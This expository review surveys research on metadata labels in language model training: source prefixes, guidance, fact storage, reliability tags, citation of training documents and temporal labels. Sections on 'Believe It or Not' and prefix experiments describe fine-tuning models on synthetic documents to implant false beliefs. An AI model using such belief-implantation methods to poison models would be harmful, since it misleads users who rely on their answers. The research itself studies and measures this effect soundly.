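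For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also had to predict the metadata line. StepFun then masked the metadata out of the loss but left it in the context, reasoning that the model had learned to use it and training could now concentrate on the documents. A model that predicts a label before reading any text can learn little beyond how common each label is and which labels go together, unlike one that predicts a label appended to the document. The unmasked stage may not have been necessary, since the smaller models of Gao and colleagues and Fan and colleagues learned to use labels that were masked from the start.

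StepFun doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without metadata. Its pre-training ablations, which change one component at a time, test the attention design and data selection. StepFun also doesn't mention a final stage of training on text without metadata in its schedule.

The base model answered 31.6% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and beat a DeepSeek base model about three times its size. But StepFun also searched its corpus for passages dense in facts and rewrote some of them to make them easier to learn, so the report provides no evidence that metadata prefixes made the model more accurate. It does show that the prefixes are workable in a very large training run.

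### Steering by contrast

Labels that do little for training can still help steer what the model writes. Fan and colleagues first tried ordinary conditional inference, placing a suitable label before each test question. The average score rose from 46.7 to 47.5 for the model trained with fixed topics, from 47.8 to 48.3 for the one trained with addresses, and from 46.6 to 47.0 for the one trained with the three-value quality score.

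The topic model improved most on CommonsenseQA, from 42.6% to 46.0%. The standard model scored 45.1% on the same test without any label, so 2.5 points of that 3.4-point gain only brought the topic model level with the standard one.

They then strengthened the effect with classifier-free guidance, a method borrowed from image generation. The model predicts the next token twice, once with the label $c$ and once with an empty slot $\varnothing$, and the method exaggerates the difference:

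$$p_\gamma(x_i)\;\propto\;p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\varnothing)\left(\frac{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)}{p(x_i\mid x_{<i},\varnothing)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0$ the label has no effect, and $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary conditional inference. Larger values favour tokens that the label makes more likely, and negative values favour tokens that it makes less likely. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that a text with this next token came from $c$, so it acts as a classifier without separate training.

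In the mirror example from the toy corpus, naming Wikipedia raised the probability of "shards" to 0.70. Guidance with $\gamma=1.5$, the value Fan and colleagues used, would raise it to about 0.80 and lower the probability of "seven" from 0.05 to about 0.01 (counting all other continuations as one word). But only 70% of the Wikipedia documents continue with "shards", so guided probabilities no longer estimate how often a word appears in the source. This makes them a poor measure of the model's confidence, which is why Fan and colleagues did not use guidance on the multiple-choice tests.

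Instead, they had models continue 50 prompts about health and 50 about history for 64 tokens each. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance combined. The table shows how much guidance changed the rating compared with using no label.

| Prompts | Label | Model trained with that type of label | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | medicalxpress.com | +0.51 | +0.14 |
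| Health | Health, Knowledge Article | +1.06 | −0.09 |
| Health | Quality Score: 5 | +0.49 | −0.28 |
| History | britannica.com | +1.03 | +1.57 |
| History | History, Knowledge Article | +1.80 | +0.85 |
| History | Quality Score: 5 | +1.09 | +1.52 |

Topic and format labels steered the model trained on them more strongly than they steered the standard model, on both health and history prompts. Addresses and quality scores did so only on health prompts. On history prompts, the standard model gained more from them, although it had never seen such labels in training. The ratings are also noisy. Without a label, the standard model should have been in the same condition in all three rows for each subject, but its average rating ranged from 7.75 to 8.37 on health and from 4.88 to 5.52 on history.

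The combined rating doesn't isolate accuracy, and the printed examples show that guidance can easily make the output less accurate. With the label for a fashion blog and $\gamma=2$, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". At $\gamma=4$, the reason it gave was too much jewellery. Such errors are unsurprising when the label doesn't suit the topic, but they also occurred with the label for a respectable source. Guided by the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a list of medical discoveries that included insulin, which was discovered in Toronto, and the X-ray, which was discovered in Würzburg.

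## How source labels affect which facts a model stores, trusts and can cite

When a model is in use, a prefix can only draw on what the model learned in training. Labels added during training may affect how many facts the model stores, which claims it relies on when it answers questions, and whether it can name the document a fact came from. The clearest experiments use invented facts, because researchers then know exactly what a model could have learned and from which documents. In most of these experiments, researchers don't pre-train a model but fine-tune a finished one, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset.

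### Storing facts among junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) pre-trained small models from scratch on biographies of fictional people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and work location, and each detail can be worded in 50 ways. One biography says that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton and later worked at Meta. The details are random, so a model can't guess them from general knowledge.

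Random details also make it possible to count knowledge in bits. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity ratio works out as

$$R=\frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0+\log_2 S_0-\frac{p_1+p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details, about $2^{47.6}$. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how badly the model predicts a person's name and details, summed over the tokens that carry the information. The score for details ranges from zero, when the model guesses evenly among all combinations and $p_2=\ln S_0$ cancels $\log_2 S_0$, to 47.6 bits per person, when it knows every detail and $p_2=0$. In a set of a million people, knowing which names exist adds about 7 bits per person, for a total of about 55 million bits.

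A model's capacity for facts depends on how often each fact appears in training, in any wording. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the number of exposures. After 1,000 exposures, models of very different sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter, and after 100 exposures about 1 bit. At those rates, a million biographies would need roughly 27 million parameters with 1,000 exposures and 55 million with 100. Most of this knowledge was usable, since models fine-tuned on questions about half of the people in the biographies could answer questions about the other half.

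Allen-Zhu and Li then cut the useful biographies to one eighth of the training text. The other seven eighths, the junk, consisted of biographies of 100 million other people. These were as true and as well written as the useful ones, but each person came up too rarely for a model to learn much about them. In some runs, every useful biography began with the same special token. The table gives the capacity for useful facts as a fraction of the capacity after 100 exposures with no junk.

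| Exposures of each useful fact | Junk, no token | Junk, token on useful biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| 300 | 1/3 | equal |
| 600 | 2/3 | not reported |
| 1,000 | about 3/4 | not reported |

At 100 exposures, the token raised capacity tenfold. The lower rows understate the damage from junk, because 1,000 exposures without junk would have given about 2 bits per parameter. Capacity in the last row is lower than that by a factor of about 2.6.

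Junk that kept repeating the biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm, even without the token, so the damage seems to come from the large number of facts that are never repeated. The token at the start of a biography can show a model that the details are worth storing, so the model can learn to store details that follow it and rely on general guesses elsewhere. The token had no meaning at first, so the model must have learned what it indicated during training. A model could have done the same with the random strings that replaced domains in MeCo.

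Allen-Zhu and Li added one token to all useful documents and none to the junk, but a developer who could sort documents that neatly could also delete the junk. They compare the token to the name wikipedia.org at the top of every Wikipedia paragraph, and they state in their abstract that domain names increase capacity. Web domains are more complicated, though, and would help only if a model can learn how useful each of thousands of domains is, including many that have both good and bad pages. Allen-Zhu and Li expect that a model can do this, but they didn't train one on such a mixture.

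The gain on real text would probably be much smaller than tenfold. The useful and junk biographies share the same sentence templates, so only the token distinguishes them until a name appears. On the web, product listings and encyclopedia articles already look different, so a label adds less. Developers also filter out much of the junk before training. These two differences could help explain why MeCo gained only about one point on its tests and hardly any on MMLU, the broad exam.

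### Learning which source to rely on

A model may store a sentence without using it to answer questions. Researchers often say a model "trusts" or "believes" a claim if it answers other questions as though the claim were true, and these words describe only this behaviour. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn from experience which source to trust, and later learn more from that source.

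They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. Short "definitions" connect an alias to a name, and each begins with one of two tags, which are random strings of six characters. In the first stage, the model also trains on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fit the definition if it has the reliable tag and never fit it if it has the unreliable one. The second stage has new aliases and definitions with the same two tags, but no questions. This example uses made-up tags:

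| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | mfkduw abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, what the answers imply | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | mfkduw qwe Curie |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer if the tag has an effect | scientist | something else, such as king |

In stage 2, the tag was the only sign of whether a definition was worth using. Over 20 runs with different random tags and aliases, the model answered in line with new definitions more often when they had the reliable tag. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was practically the same for both types of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce both equally well but made more use of those with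 the reliable tag. Ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

Tags affect what the model learns only if they are informative. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags and went by whether the definition fitted the answers. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on it than on the answers, and took up false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. If this carried over to real sources, a model would take up the occasional errors in a mostly accurate reference work more readily than the true statements on a forum.

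The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one experiment they trained a language model from scratch, using a very small model and a toy task in which aliases stood for numbers. The effect was weak but statistically clear. This shows that the effect doesn't require earlier training on ordinary language, but the experiment was very different from pre-training on web documents.

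One result doesn't fit the idea of growing trust. Some stage 2 definitions had a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. In that test, the first stage seems to have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation, and when they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

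The way training on a definition changes the weights may partly explain the main effect. The change helps the model answer a question about the same alias only if training on the question would have moved the weights in a similar direction. After stage 1, these directions were more similar for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on any of them. Another hypothesis is that the model looks up which tag a definition had and ignores the unreliable ones. This seems unlikely because probes couldn't recover the tag from the model's internal activity while it read a question, at least with the standard word order.

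*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect as an inference in which the model infers a source's reliability from earlier training text and applies the conclusion to later text. Reliability here can only mean agreement with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could count as reliable by this measure, since its supporters' pages confirm one another.

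### When a warning on a document fails

Random tags can reduce how much a model learns from a document, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that plainly stating that the document is false mostly doesn't. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, already an assistant, on 40,000 generated documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The claims they tested ranged from plausible recent events to "egregious" ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The fine-tuned model usually answered as though the claim were true, and it kept to all but the least plausible claims when another model argued against them.

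Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also listed the false parts, and a third attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". All three weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in other claims. Yet when the model was shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it readily answered no. A model can evidently recognise a warning in a prompt and still learn the claim when trained on the same document.

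Slocum and colleagues also varied the standing of the people quoted in the documents, citing famous institutions, invented ones or none, and found no clear difference in the results. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this changed more of the text than swapping names did.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reports a similar failure: models fine-tuned on documents labelled as fictional both before and after the text identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman's remedy leaves the documents unchanged and uses a separate trained module to edit the weight updates. The wording of a warning may also matter. In an informal LessWrong post, gabeorosan describes fine-tuning runs in which a flat denial had little effect, but naming a well-known fiction author or adding an expert's rebuttal clearly lowered belief. The evidence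 is weak, but the result is plausible because training data probably contains far more novels and rebuttals than documents that open with a statement that they are false.

Arbitrary tags most likely worked where explicit warnings failed because the tags had consequences in training. In stage 1, a model that relied on definitions with the unreliable tag would answer questions wrongly and incur higher loss. The documents with disclaimers came with no such questions, so nothing in the training text penalised the model for carrying a false claim over to other contexts or pushed it to learn that the disclaimer mattered. This would also explain why gravity was an exception, since what the model had already learned contradicted those documents, much as the answers in stage 1 contradicted the unreliable definitions.

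The amount of text may matter too. An alias had a single one-line definition, whereas 40,000 documents supported each false claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models given conflicting claims in a prompt answer with the claim from the more credible source, but that repeating a claim can reverse this. Repetition in a prompt isn't the same as repetition in training, so this evidence is only suggestive.

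Differences in measurement may also explain part of the disagreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues detected a small gap by averaging many runs. On some of Slocum and colleagues' tests, belief in the more plausible claims was near its maximum after 20 million tokens of one-sided documents, so a disclaimer would have needed a large effect to be detected. A fairer comparison would give both labels the same number of documents and add questions that contradict the disclaimed claims.

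One version of the warning did work. Slocum and colleagues turned the documents into conversations and began each with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. Once the instruction was removed, the model no longer believed them. They suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model but not its usual behaviour. A simpler explanation is that an assistant told to pretend already finds the false statements likely, so changing its beliefs would barely reduce the loss. But then the longest disclaimer should also have worked, since it summarised the claims too, and it affected only the egregious ones. The conversation format seems to matter, because the same instruction on ordinary documents lowered belief but did not prevent it for every claim.

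These results suggest that metadata conditioning won't keep a falsehood out of answers generated without a label merely by naming an unreliable source. Other documents probably contradict a popular myth on a forum, in which case a model could learn to discount the forum. An obscure falsehood that no other document disputes is more like the claims in the disclaimer experiments, and the model might well learn it as fact despite the label. The same reasoning should apply to descriptions of a source's type, such as those in *KoCo*. But all the main evidence comes from fine-tuning, where a model sees one narrow set of claims after it has learned nearly everything else. In pre-training, it would see each source thousands of times alongside documents that confirm or contradict it, which gives it a better chance to learn how reliable the source is.

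*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models weigh good and bad sources, describes existing models trained with metadata as small proofs of concept. It predicts that more capable ones will learn the relevant skills, but doesn't test this.

### Documents that begin with their own facts

Disclaimers may also have failed because they were all alike. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger used a different prefix for each claim. They generated about ten thousand false claims and a few hundred documents for each, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to predict each document after a prefix. The prefix stated the claim that the document presented as true, rather than the document's source. As in MeCo, they excluded the prefix from the training loss.

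Sutradhar and Roger tested whether the model would act on a claim in the prefix that it had never trained on. They counted a response as belief only if it followed the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The held-out claims came from the same generator as the training claims. The rates were lower on false claims from two public datasets.

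A prefix produced shallower belief than training on documents about one claim. On questions about a claim's consequences, the model nearly matched separate models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. But it gave way more often when a user pushed back, and it did worse on claims about events after its original training data ended, partly because it kept citing the prompt as its source for them. Sutradhar and Roger raised the scores by using reinforcement learning to discourage such citations, but they caution that this also trained the model against the behaviour they were measuring.

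They also used a method that translates the model's internal activity into words. When the prefix contained a false claim, the method produced words such as "false" and "wrong" from the original model's activity. In the fine-tuned model, a false claim in the prefix looked much like a true one.

The study shows that a model can learn to rely on its prefix in general, given enough varied examples in which the prefix helps to predict the text. When a model follows its prefix closely, its accuracy depends on what the prefix leads it to say. In one printed example, the model invented authorities to support the false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated.

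### Naming the document a fact came from

Labels could also help users check an answer, if the model could cite the training document that supports it. Ordinary models are bad at this. Earlier studies cited in *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked for references from memory invented up to 91% of them. Assistants usually avoid the problem by searching for documents when asked a question and citing what they find, but these citations don't show where the model's own knowledge came from.

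Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to link facts to their sources during training. They took TinyLlama, a pre-trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 documents (continued pre-training). Each document mixed facts about two to four invented people, and each fact appeared in only one document. Every document had an identifier made from the first letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the documents, teaching it to answer and add the identifier. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only during continued pre-training.

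Unlike MeCo's addresses, the identifier stays in the training loss, and its position made a large difference:

| Position of the identifier | Citing documents from the other half | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | poor | less accurate answers, much higher perplexity on ordinary text |
| Once, at the end | poor | little extra text |
| Once, at the end, with the model reciting the rest of the document before it cites | fairly good | longer training examples and answers |
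| After every sentence | good | about 80% more training text, highest perplexity |

With the identifier at the start, the model probably learned to rely on seeing one before any fact, much as the model trained with addresses throughout did badly without them. An identifier at the end teaches the model to name a document after reading all of it, but a question concerns one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence ties it to each fact separately.

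With repetition, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was right 47.3% of the time, so it got both right on about 42% of all questions. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that learning the sources also strengthened the model's knowledge. But better answers don't necessarily come with better citations. Fully random eight-digit identifiers raised correct answers to 95.9% but lowered correct citations to 39.8%.

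Citation also depended on data augmentation, which here meant training on three copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. The model apparently has to be trained on the same identifier with the same facts in several arrangements before it can connect the two. The method takes a lot of compute because the three copies triple the text, and any repeated identifiers add more. Khalifa and colleagues propose applying it only to sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia.

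Real documents are harder because they are longer, they overlap, and questions seldom use their exact words. Huang and colleagues moved on to Wikipedia pages, general web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents that no model could have seen, and used titles as identifiers. They again used continued pre-training, on Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. With a title at the end of each document, the models could cite passages they had memorised word for word, but they rarely learned to cite the right document for a paraphrase. Placing titles closer to each fact helped only slightly.

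Their method, Active Indexing, adds generated questions and answers that restate the facts in new forms. In some examples, the model sees a document's title and must answer a question about its contents. In others, it sees an answer, often combining several documents, and must name the sources. Citation precision improved on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points over using titles alone. Huang and colleagues found that the extra data helped both because it repeated facts in more varied forms and because it trained the model directly to use titles. Citations were still improving when the generated text reached 16 times the size of the original corpus, so good results on a full pre-training corpus could require a great deal of computation.

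GPT-4.1, a much larger commercial model from 2025, gave better answers than the Qwen models but less reliable citations, which suggests that storing more facts isn't enough for a model to learn where they came from. Citing from memory worked better than citing from search results when the search returned poor documents, and worse when it returned good ones. Combining the two methods worked best overall.

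In both studies the model can cite only identifiers from its training corpus, so it can't cite a source that doesn't exist. It can still attach a real title to a made-up detail, and a correct citation may lead to a document that is itself wrong. The model also predicts the citation when it cites from memory, and it can learn to name a suitable document even if it learned the fact from a different one. The citations are still useful because a reader can open the document and check whether the claim is there.

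## Why a model trained with metadata can do worse on short, unlabelled prompts

Training with labels seems to make a model worse at inferring the source of a short, unlabelled prompt. The clearest evidence comes from *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, in which Rei Higuchi and colleagues trained small models on artificial text. They generated the text themselves, so they knew the hidden source of each example.

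### Text with a known hidden source

The texts come from formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building a sequence. Each text starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after five rounds the text is between 32 and 243 tokens long. Each round uses one of two rule sets, chosen at random for each text, so there are 32 possible grammars. The metadata are a list of these choices.

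In a version with two levels, rule set 0 replaces the starting symbol with AB at the first level, and rule set 1 replaces it with BA. At the second level, rule set 0 turns A into 10 or 010 and B into 11 or 000, while rule set 1 turns A into 00 or 111 and B into 01 or 101. The second row of the table is Higuchi and colleagues' example, and the rest is an invented extension.

| First choice | Second choice | Possible texts |
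|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1011, 10000, 01011, 010000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0001, 00101, 11101, 111101 |
| 1 | 0 | 1110, 11010, 00010, 000010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0100, 01111, 10100, 101111 |

A text that begins with 0 could come from any of the four grammars. One that begins with 00 must come from the second or third row, and a label giving only the first choice would identify which one. Without a label, the model needs more of the text to identify the grammar.

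In the full experiment, labels revealed none of the five choices, only the first, the first three or all five. Blank tokens replaced the hidden choices, so every text had a prefix of the same length. The prefix was all blanks in half of the labelled models' training texts, all of the standard model's training texts and all prompts in the main tests. The training loss excluded the prefix, as in MeCo. The models had 12 layers and were about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

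### Equal loss, broken continuations

Training with labels made no difference to the loss on unlabelled text. Higuchi and colleagues also compared the loss at five positions, from the beginning of the text to the 50th token, and the four models never differed by more than 0.0005. When the prompt included a label, models trained with labels had a much lower loss, so they had learned to use the labels.

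The researchers then used linear probes to recover the five choices from the model's internal activity. They thought labels might make this easier, but accuracy fell. With five tokens of text, probes on the models trained with three or five choices did about as well as guessing, while probes on the standard model did clearly better. With 50 or 100 tokens, most of the gap disappeared.

In the third test, the models had to complete a text from its opening. Grammatical accuracy is the share of completed texts that obey the rules.

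| Choices revealed in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| First | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| First three | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a five-token prompt, accuracy drops sharply for the two models trained with the most detailed labels. With ten tokens, the model trained with three choices is more accurate than the standard model, and with 25 tokens the model trained with all five matches it. Labels improve accuracy on longer prompts by at most about 7 points, far less than the losses at five tokens, and the model trained with all five choices gains almost nothing at any length.

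The test accepted texts that combine rule sets in ways no single grammar allows. In the small example, 0011 is such a text, because it takes A from one rule set and B from the other. A score of zero therefore means the model wrote text that was wrong under every combination of rules, such as 0010.

These results are hard to reconcile with the equal losses. At position 5, all four models had a loss of 0.8866 or 0.8867, yet one completed 81% of texts correctly and another completed none. If the model with full labels really gave valid endings a combined probability of only 1%, its total loss on a text would be at least $-\ln 0.01\approx4.6$ above the lowest achievable, because every test text is valid. Over a text of roughly a hundred tokens, that is about 0.05 per token, a hundred times the largest difference between the models. The standard model could have had the same amount of extra loss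 for some other reason, but that would be quite a coincidence.

The way the models generated text may explain the puzzle. A model that always picks the most likely token can go wrong at an ambiguous point and ruin the whole text, even if its probabilities are reasonable. The one-token results suggest that the models generated text this way. Three models scored exactly zero, and the fourth averaged 0.200 with a spread of 0.400, which is possible only if each run scored either 0 or 1. If the models had sampled tokens from their probabilities, some completions in each run should have succeeded and others failed.

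If this is right, training with labels harmed the models' most likely answers more than their probabilities. That would still matter, since many applications use the most likely answer. It would not explain the poor probe results, although a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

Higuchi and colleagues also found no significant difference in calibration between the models. In an appendix, they measured expected calibration error on next-token predictions without labels, and the error fell during training for all models. But this measure pools tokens from the whole text, and the first five tokens are only a small part of it, so poor calibration on short prompts could go unnoticed.

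### Two skills in one answer

Higuchi and colleagues explain the trade-off by dividing prediction into steps. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation, $j$ for the label and $G$ for the full grammar. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{j}\sum_{G}p(y\mid x,G)\;p(G\mid x,j)\;p(j\mid x)$$

This is the mixture formula with the source split into the part the label specifies and the part it leaves open. From right to left, the terms describe the model inferring the label from the prompt, then inferring the rest of the grammar, and then predicting the text.

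When training supplies $j$, the model can learn the other two factors more easily because it has fewer grammars to choose from. But it doesn't learn to infer $j$ from labelled texts. The standard model learns this from every text, while the labelled models learn it from only half of theirs. In a long prompt, $j$ is easy to infer, so the labelled models benefit from their better knowledge of what each source writes. In a short prompt, their weaker ability to infer $j$ hurts them more than that knowledge helps.

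The formula holds for any model that fits the data perfectly, so it doesn't imply that labels weaken inference. The evidence for that comes from the probes. Higuchi and colleagues argue that the two effects cancel in the average loss. But if inference is worst early in a text, loss should be higher there, and it wasn't.

The earlier toy corpus of Wikipedia and a joke forum shows what the trade-off could mean for a short factual question. Suppose someone asks, "What happens if you break a mirror?", and the wording makes Wikipedia 70% likely as the source. As before, "shards" and "seven" have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.05 on Wikipedia, and 0.05 and 0.80 on the forum.

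| Weight given to Wikipedia | "shards" | "seven" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, inferred correctly from the wording | 0.505 | 0.275 |
| 0.5, with no inference from the wording | 0.375 | 0.425 |

Both models in this invented example can predict exactly what each source would say. The second gives the superstition as its most likely answer only because it did not use a clue about the source.

The same weakness could also make an answer more accurate. If the wording had suggested that the prompt came from the forum, a model that didn't infer this would have given "shards" a higher probability than one that did. Poor source inference therefore makes answers depend more on the model's default mix of sources and less on the prompt, which may or may not increase hallucination. It makes no difference to facts on which all sources agree, such as who wrote *Middlemarch*.

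### The effect in real text

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* looked for the same pattern in models trained on web pages. Fan and colleagues tested each model on unlabelled prompts, first with no solved examples and then with five. The table gives average scores on nine tests.

| Label used in training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
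| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| All of these | 46.2 | 46.0 |
| MeCo (address, then cooldown) | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that training with addresses helps only with longer prompts, and they see this as confirming the grammar experiments. Results for the other labels were similar. Relative to standard training, six of the seven labelled models did better with five examples in the prompt than with none, and only the model trained with all the labels did worse.

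Even without examples, the model trained with addresses beat the standard model on seven of the nine tests, so the conclusion about addresses is too strong. Its average was only slightly higher because it scored 2.7 points lower on WinoGrande. On the other eight tests, it gained about 0.6 points without examples and 1.2 points with five, so the benefit still grew with the longer prompt.

It is also unclear whether length produced the benefit, because solved examples also show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage of several sentences, so its prompts are long even without examples. If length alone brought out the benefit, it should have appeared there, but addresses added only 0.2 points with or without examples. A better experiment would add neutral text to the same questions, or add text that reveals the source without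 showing how to answer.

The probes in *Beyond URLs* gave the opposite result on real text, where the standard model did worst. But Fan and colleagues let the models read up to 100 tokens of each document before probing, and in the grammar experiments the disadvantage had largely disappeared by that point. Both studies could be right if training with labels makes a model worse at inferring a document's source from a few words but better at inferring it from a paragraph. Probing the web-trained models after five or ten words would test this.

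### How much of this carries over to large models

The problem is probably smaller in natural language than in the grammar experiments. All 32 grammars build their strings from the same small set of symbols, so it is hard to tell from five tokens which grammar produced them, whereas five English words are often enough to recognise a recipe or a legal contract. A full label also determines the grammar, while Fan and colleagues point out that metadata can't capture all the complexity of natural language.

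Model size may also matter. StepFun tests its training data choices on 30-billion-parameter models because it found that smaller models can't memorise rare patterns well and give a biased picture of which data are useful. The comparisons with and without solved examples used 1.5-billion-parameter models, and the grammar models were smaller still.

An assistant also seldom starts from only five tokens, because the developer's instructions and the conversation format usually come first. These show that an assistant is answering, but may give little information about which kind of document has the right answer. The problem could therefore persist in a less obvious form.

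Higuchi and colleagues advise developers not to use labels that contain more information than the model could infer from a typical prompt. The web results don't fit this advice very well. A full address is much harder to infer from a question than a topic is, yet the model trained with addresses did better than the one trained with topics when prompts contained no examples. Perhaps the gains from addresses were large enough to hide the disadvantage, or the model may only need to infer the general type of document rather than the exact label.

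### Whether bare text at the end is enough

A cooldown might prevent the worse performance on short prompts by training the model to infer the source. The grammar study didn't include one. Half of its models' training used bare text, compared with 10% in MeCo, and they still failed on short prompts. The comparison is loose, though, because MeCo's 10% was still a lot of text, 16 billion tokens in the main experiment.

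The most direct evidence is the half-point shortfall of Fan and colleagues' MeCo model on prompts without examples, which suggests that the cooldown did not fully remove the disadvantage of training with metadata. But CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande account for about nine tenths of the shortfall, and the scores include no measure of variation between training runs.

Gao and colleagues tested their MeCo model on four tests without examples in the prompt, but didn't report the standard model's scores under the same conditions. Their comparison of cooldown lengths used five examples, so it can't show whether a longer cooldown would help with short prompts. They have released their models, and it would take little compute to find out how the standard and MeCo versions compare on the same questions without examples.

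A developer could also train the model directly to infer the source. Placing labels after the text does this, but only for whole passages, so the model gets little practice with short prompts. Castillo and colleagues train their model to predict the features of each segment from the text before it. They show that, with perfect training, these predictions would equal the true probability of each feature given that text. In their conversation data, every turn starts a new segment, so a short question can be the only text the model has when it predicts the features of the reply.

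## Conditioning on date and place when the right answer varies

A short question often leaves out the date or country it concerns. "Who is the prime minister?" has different answers in London and Delhi, and in 2011 and 2018. A model may have learned all of these and still give the wrong one, so metadata should help most with questions like this. Experiments with dates and with countries have both found that labelling the training documents helps. But some of the reported gains come partly from naming the year or country in the prompt, so the benefit of the labels themselves is smaller.

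### Year prefixes

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues ran the first detailed test with dates in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). They trained Google's T5, a model that fills gaps in text, for another 300,000 steps on news sentences from 2010 to 2018. Each sentence had a prefix such as "year: 2014" and a gap in place of a name or a date.

Without a year prefix, the model's best prediction is an average over years, given by the mixture formula with years in place of sources. Between 2010 and 2018, Gordon Brown was British prime minister for about 4% of the period, David Cameron for 69% and Theresa May for 27%. If the news named the prime minister equally often throughout, a model without dates should give Cameron a probability of about 0.69, whatever year the user has in mind. A year prefix lets the model learn a separate answer for each year.

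To measure this, Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The statements cover nine relations that change over time, such as a person's employer, party or sports team. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should end with Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. They trained the models on a small number of these statements to teach the format, then tested them on statements about different people and organisations.

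The table compares three ways of training on the same news. Scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model with year prefixes | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

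Year prefixes added 1.5 points on both tests for the training period. The separate models did best on news from those years but worst on later news, and they needed nine times as many parameters. The undated model did better on long-lasting facts and the separate models on facts that stay true for less than five years, with the year-prefix model in between.

The undated model received the test statements without a year, so it could not determine which of several correct answers the test required. Its disadvantage therefore reflects both the lack of dates in training and the lack of a date in the question. The gap would probably have been smaller if the researchers had included the year in its questions.

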